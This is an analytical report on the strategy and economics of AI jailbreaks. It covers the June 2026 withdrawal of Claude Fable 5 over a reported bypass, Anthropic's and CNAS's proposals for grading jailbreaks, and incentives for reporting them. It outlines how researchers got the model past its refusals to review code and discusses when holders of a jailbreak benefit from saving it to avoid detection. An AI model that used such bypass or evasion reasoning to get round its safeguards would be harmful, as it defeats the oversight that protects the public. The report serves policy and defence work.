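Even keeping a jailbreak in reserve is risky. Its holder has to test it on the provider's system, whereas a software exploit can be tested on a private copy of the program. If each monthly test had a 5% chance of revealing the jailbreak to the provider, the holder would have a 46% chance of losing it within a year. Without tests, the holder may not find out until the day of the attack that it stopped working months earlier.

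Better monitoring makes a jailbreak less valuable but gives its holder more reason to save it. In Axelrod and Iliev's die example, with persistence at 0.8, lowering stealth from 0.7 to 0.2 cuts an exploit's value from 9.5 to 4.7 and raises the best threshold for using it from 1 to 3. A provider that improves its monitoring could therefore see fewer attacks partly because some holders are waiting.

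Retraining a model may stop a jailbreak by accident, much as code rewrites ended 21 of the exploits in RAND's study. OpenAI trains some of its GPT-5.6 classifiers separately for each model because the internal signals they read differ between models, so a jailbreak that gets past one set may fail against another. Retraining can also weaken a safeguard. GPT-5.6 Sol gave safe replies to 94.3% of the most severe biological test requests, slightly below GPT-5.5's 95.8%. These figures exclude the classifiers, so they do not show that the whole system became weaker.

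Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, are the opposite case. Their developers cannot repair copies that other people already have or see traffic from private machines, so persistence and stealth are both close to 1. But the model in the file never improves, so its holder has no reason to save a jailbreak for later unless a better target might appear. Often the holder doesn't need a special jailbreak, because basic techniques can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals.

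Open-weight models also limit the value of a jailbreak for a hosted model, because attackers can use them instead. The Institute's report cites estimates that open-weight models trail the leading closed models by four to eight months. Anthropic's draft system for rating jailbreaks accounts for such alternatives. According to SecurityBrief UK, it rates a cyber jailbreak as severe only if the jailbreak offers more than what is already widely available, or greatly reduces the skill, time or resources an attacker needs.

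The same reasoning weakens the case for waiting. The formula assumes that a jailbreak gains value whenever the best models improve. But if open-weight models improve at the same pace, each doubling adds equally to what attackers can do with and without a jailbreak. The difference then stays constant, so the best policy is to act at once. Waiting for better models would make sense only if the leading closed models pulled further ahead, or if an extra month of lead became more valuable as models improved.

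## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak dispute of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models because of a reported jailbreak of one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models. The dispute led to two proposals for grading jailbreaks and changed what people can expect if they report one.

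### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

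Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. CNAS writes that US officials also heard of jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies, and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

The department used its power over exports, which CNAS says no government department had used against an AI model before. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for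 everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer, was running a script that messaged Fable 5 every minute, and the script stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm. Anthropic says the letter did not detail the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. It advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

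### How access returned

On 15 June, dozens of security experts called on the government to "Free Fable" in an open letter, CyberScoop reports. Talks followed in Washington. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days offline.

Claude Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI disagreed with another part of the department, which had found the old safeguards inadequate.

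The repair took at most three weeks, counting from the model's release, while OpenAI's repairs before it launched GPT-5.6 took up to 36 days. But few developers will have a stronger reason to hurry, so this speed may not be typical.

The withdrawal also affected anyone else who was saving a jailbreak for Fable 5, because Anthropic ended all use of the model in one evening. Anyone who needed their jailbreak that week could not use it. A holder who could wait would have lost only 19 days if the jailbreak still worked afterwards, and one based on a different technique may well have got past the new classifier.

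### How serious the jailbreak was

On the evening of the order, Anthropic called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company said it involved a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. On 30 June, Anthropic added that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. When it repeated the work with other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

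CNAS quotes the administration as saying that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". A credible source is good evidence that the bypass worked, which Anthropic accepted, but much weaker evidence of how much harm the bypass could do.

Some observers doubted that severity was the real issue. Senator Warner told CyberScoop that the administration had made no secret of its hostility to Anthropic and had often weakened other export controls. Willison quotes an Axios report in which an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might be a better attitude from the company. An anonymous remark cannot establish a motive, but it suggests that factors other than the technical findings mattered.

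Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the researchers' paper after Anthropic shared it with her. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that test the repairs.

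Moussouris argues that this was ordinary defensive work. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and a model that refuses to help them is worse at securing software. In an interview with Kahn (2026) of Fortune, she agreed that the bypass was easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk from attackers.

A script that tests a fix usually has to trigger the flaw, so Moussouris's test scripts and Anthropic's exploit demonstration may be the same code. Whether such code serves defence or attack depends on who runs it and on which machine, which neither a classifier nor the Commerce Department can determine from the code.

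Anthropic's comparison shows that other models could do everything in the report, but the report covered known and planted flaws. The HoF-Bench results suggest that a test on easy flaws would hide most of Fable 5's advantage. A better test would use the same bypass on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post does not describe such a test. The officials' worry was therefore reasonable, but an untested possibility is a weak reason to withdraw a product with hundreds of millions of users.

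Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, but it admits that the block also makes the model refuse some coding requests. In July Moussouris was still complaining about "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a jailbreak. When an AI researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 in another way, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that getting the model past its conversational refusals did not count, because the separate classifiers were still working. Many researchers would call getting past those refusals a jailbreak, if a minor one.

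### Anthropic's severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In the same post, Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
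| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, building exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block until Anthropic can restrict access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws, installing patches | Allow |

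The Amazon requests fall into more than one risk category. Fixing known flaws is benign, and finding flaws that an ordinary model could also find is low-risk, but Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk whether or not other models can do it. On that reading, Fable 5's demonstration code was a small example of what its safeguards were supposed to stop.

To grade a jailbreak, an assessor scores it on four axes:

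- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level results, or a significant saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
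- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if the result is dangerous on its own, such as a hidden critical flaw in widely used software, or if the weakness will take a long time to fix. If capability gain is 0, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 without further scoring.

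Capability gain depends on when the jailbreak is used. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, the critical flaw in Log4j that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that found the flaw just before then would have been serious, but one that finds it today scores nothing, because every scanner detects the flaw. At the other end of the scale, Anthropic gives a CJS-4 rating to a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

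For the most severe class of jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and says it will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and let officials test the fixes.

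By Anthropic's own comparison, the Amazon report would probably be graded CJS-0. The rule behind this grade is sensible, but it makes the grade depend on which rival models and flaws the assessor chooses, and Anthropic, the assessor here, had just lost its main product for 19 days. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object more generally that developers grade reports themselves and have a reason to understate their severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also have an interest, since they look for jailbreaks professionally.

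In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a very similar scale with four scores from 0 to 3. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

### CNAS's proposal and a worked example

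CNAS published its proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, and wants the government to do the grading. CAISI and the NSA would meet model providers every month to judge whether attackers or defenders were ahead. They would also run a permanent office that receives new jailbreaks, reproduces them, tries them on other companies' models, rates them and decides when the public may know. The rating has four axes:

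- Universality is whether the jailbreak works for one request, for many in one field or across several fields.
- Depth is whether it works for a single question, a longer conversation or a long task by an AI agent.
- Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting material is, compared with what people can already get.
- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

Suppose a researcher finds wording that makes a hosted model search image-handling code for flaws, and the model finds the missing check in Heron, the hypothetical messaging app. No other available model can find this flaw. The wording works on many programs, but only for finding flaws. Each search takes a long conversation and several hours of skilled prompting. The researcher tells only the developer.

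| | Anthropic's scale | CNAS's axes |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to an attacker | Capability gain: high | Unlocks: high |
| Range of uses | Breadth: moderate, one task on many programs | Universality: moderate, many requests in one field |
| Length of task | No separate axis | Depth: moderate, a longer conversation |
| Work needed for an attack | Ease of weaponization: low | No separate axis |
| Access to the technique | Discoverability: 0 | Diffusion: lowest, one person |

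On Anthropic's scale, the low scores for weaponization and discoverability would keep the total down. An assessor could still raise the level because the flaw is well hidden and Heron is widely used, so a final rating of medium or high seems reasonable. CNAS gives no formula for combining its axes, so officials would have to use judgement. It would be proportionate for the developer to block the wording and for someone to warn Heron's maker, but the example gives no reason to withdraw the model.

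If the researcher posted the wording online, both ratings would rise. If a free, downloadable model could later find the same flaws, the jailbreak would drop straight to CJS-0, but only one of CNAS's four ratings would fall.

Neither scheme deals well with a jailbreak that an attacker keeps secret for later use. Defenders who eventually discovered it might score it 0 for discoverability, because it had taken months of specialist work and nobody else knew of it. But the discoverability axis measures the risk that a technique will spread, and a well-funded group that already has the jailbreak may not need others to have it.

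### Reporting, selling or keeping a jailbreak

A finder's gains from reporting a jailbreak depend on its subject and the developer. Anthropic pays nothing for reports through its new channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the channel's other terms unusually good. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. The paid programmes for biological and chemical jailbreaks are stricter, and participants in Anthropic's need the company's consent to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed.

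Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) offer less, excluding jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. He and Gleave suspect that this is partly because developers fear lawsuits, since acknowledging a report creates a record that victims could use against them.

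Someone who reports a cyber jailbreak to Anthropic gives away work that may have taken days. People who have a salary or want to build a reputation may accept that. Reporting is also legally risky, because looking for harmful answers breaks most developers' terms of use and the usual protections for security researchers may not apply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's earlier warning that a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market if legitimate channels don't pay well. The warning is plausible, but it is not evidence that anyone has done so.

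Honest users can also have a reason not to report jailbreaks. A security tester who finds that a slightly different request gets past an overcautious filter can do more work with the model. If the tester reports this, the developer will probably block the request and tighten the filter for everyone, as Anthropic did in June. Some unreported jailbreaks may therefore belong to defenders.

The official reaction to the Amazon report showed that a company can also lose sales by reporting a jailbreak. Amazon sells access to Fable 5 through its cloud service and was a Glasswing partner, so its researchers' finding interrupted its own business. If a cloud company earned $1 million a day from a model, a 19-day suspension would cost it $19 million in sales, so even a 1% chance of causing one would cost $190,000 on average, nearly four times OpenAI's $50,000 bounty. Such a company would rather tell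 the developer privately than involve the government. A competitor has the opposite incentive, because a report to officials might take a rival's product off the market. Even a hostile state might gain more from publicising a minor jailbreak than from using it, if the publicity took a good tool away from American defenders.

But the pressure also made Anthropic more willing to listen to jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic has an open reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks but a closed one for biological and chemical weapons, and they attribute the difference to the government's intervention. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* suggests that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages because the episode alarmed it. The likely overall effect is more reports to developers and fewer to governments, though nobody has published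 the counts that would confirm this.

Predictable responses would make finders less reluctant to report, because they would know that a minor report leads to a minor reaction. CNAS's process aims for this predictability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would instead have an independent clearinghouse grade reports, tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and pay finders from a fund that the developers contribute to. Like Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse would be an attractive target for thieves.

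### Jailbreaks that governments keep

Under CNAS's plan, the NSA would receive working jailbreaks for many companies' models, but CNAS does not propose a rule on whether the agency could use them for espionage. Neither its proposal nor Anthropic's statements on the dispute mention any government's policy on jailbreaks that it finds and keeps. The US review process for software flaws might not apply, because it excludes the misuse of ordinary features, and an agency could argue that a jailbreak made of ordinary requests falls under that exclusion. The UK AI Security Institute has passed jailbreaks it found to OpenAI, but it is a testing body, and an intelligence service would not be bound to do the same.

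American agencies may have little need to stockpile jailbreaks for American models. Anthropic has promised designated government partners early access to its most capable models, and a partner with direct access does not have to get past the public safeguards. Governments without such an arrangement have more reason to keep the jailbreaks they find.
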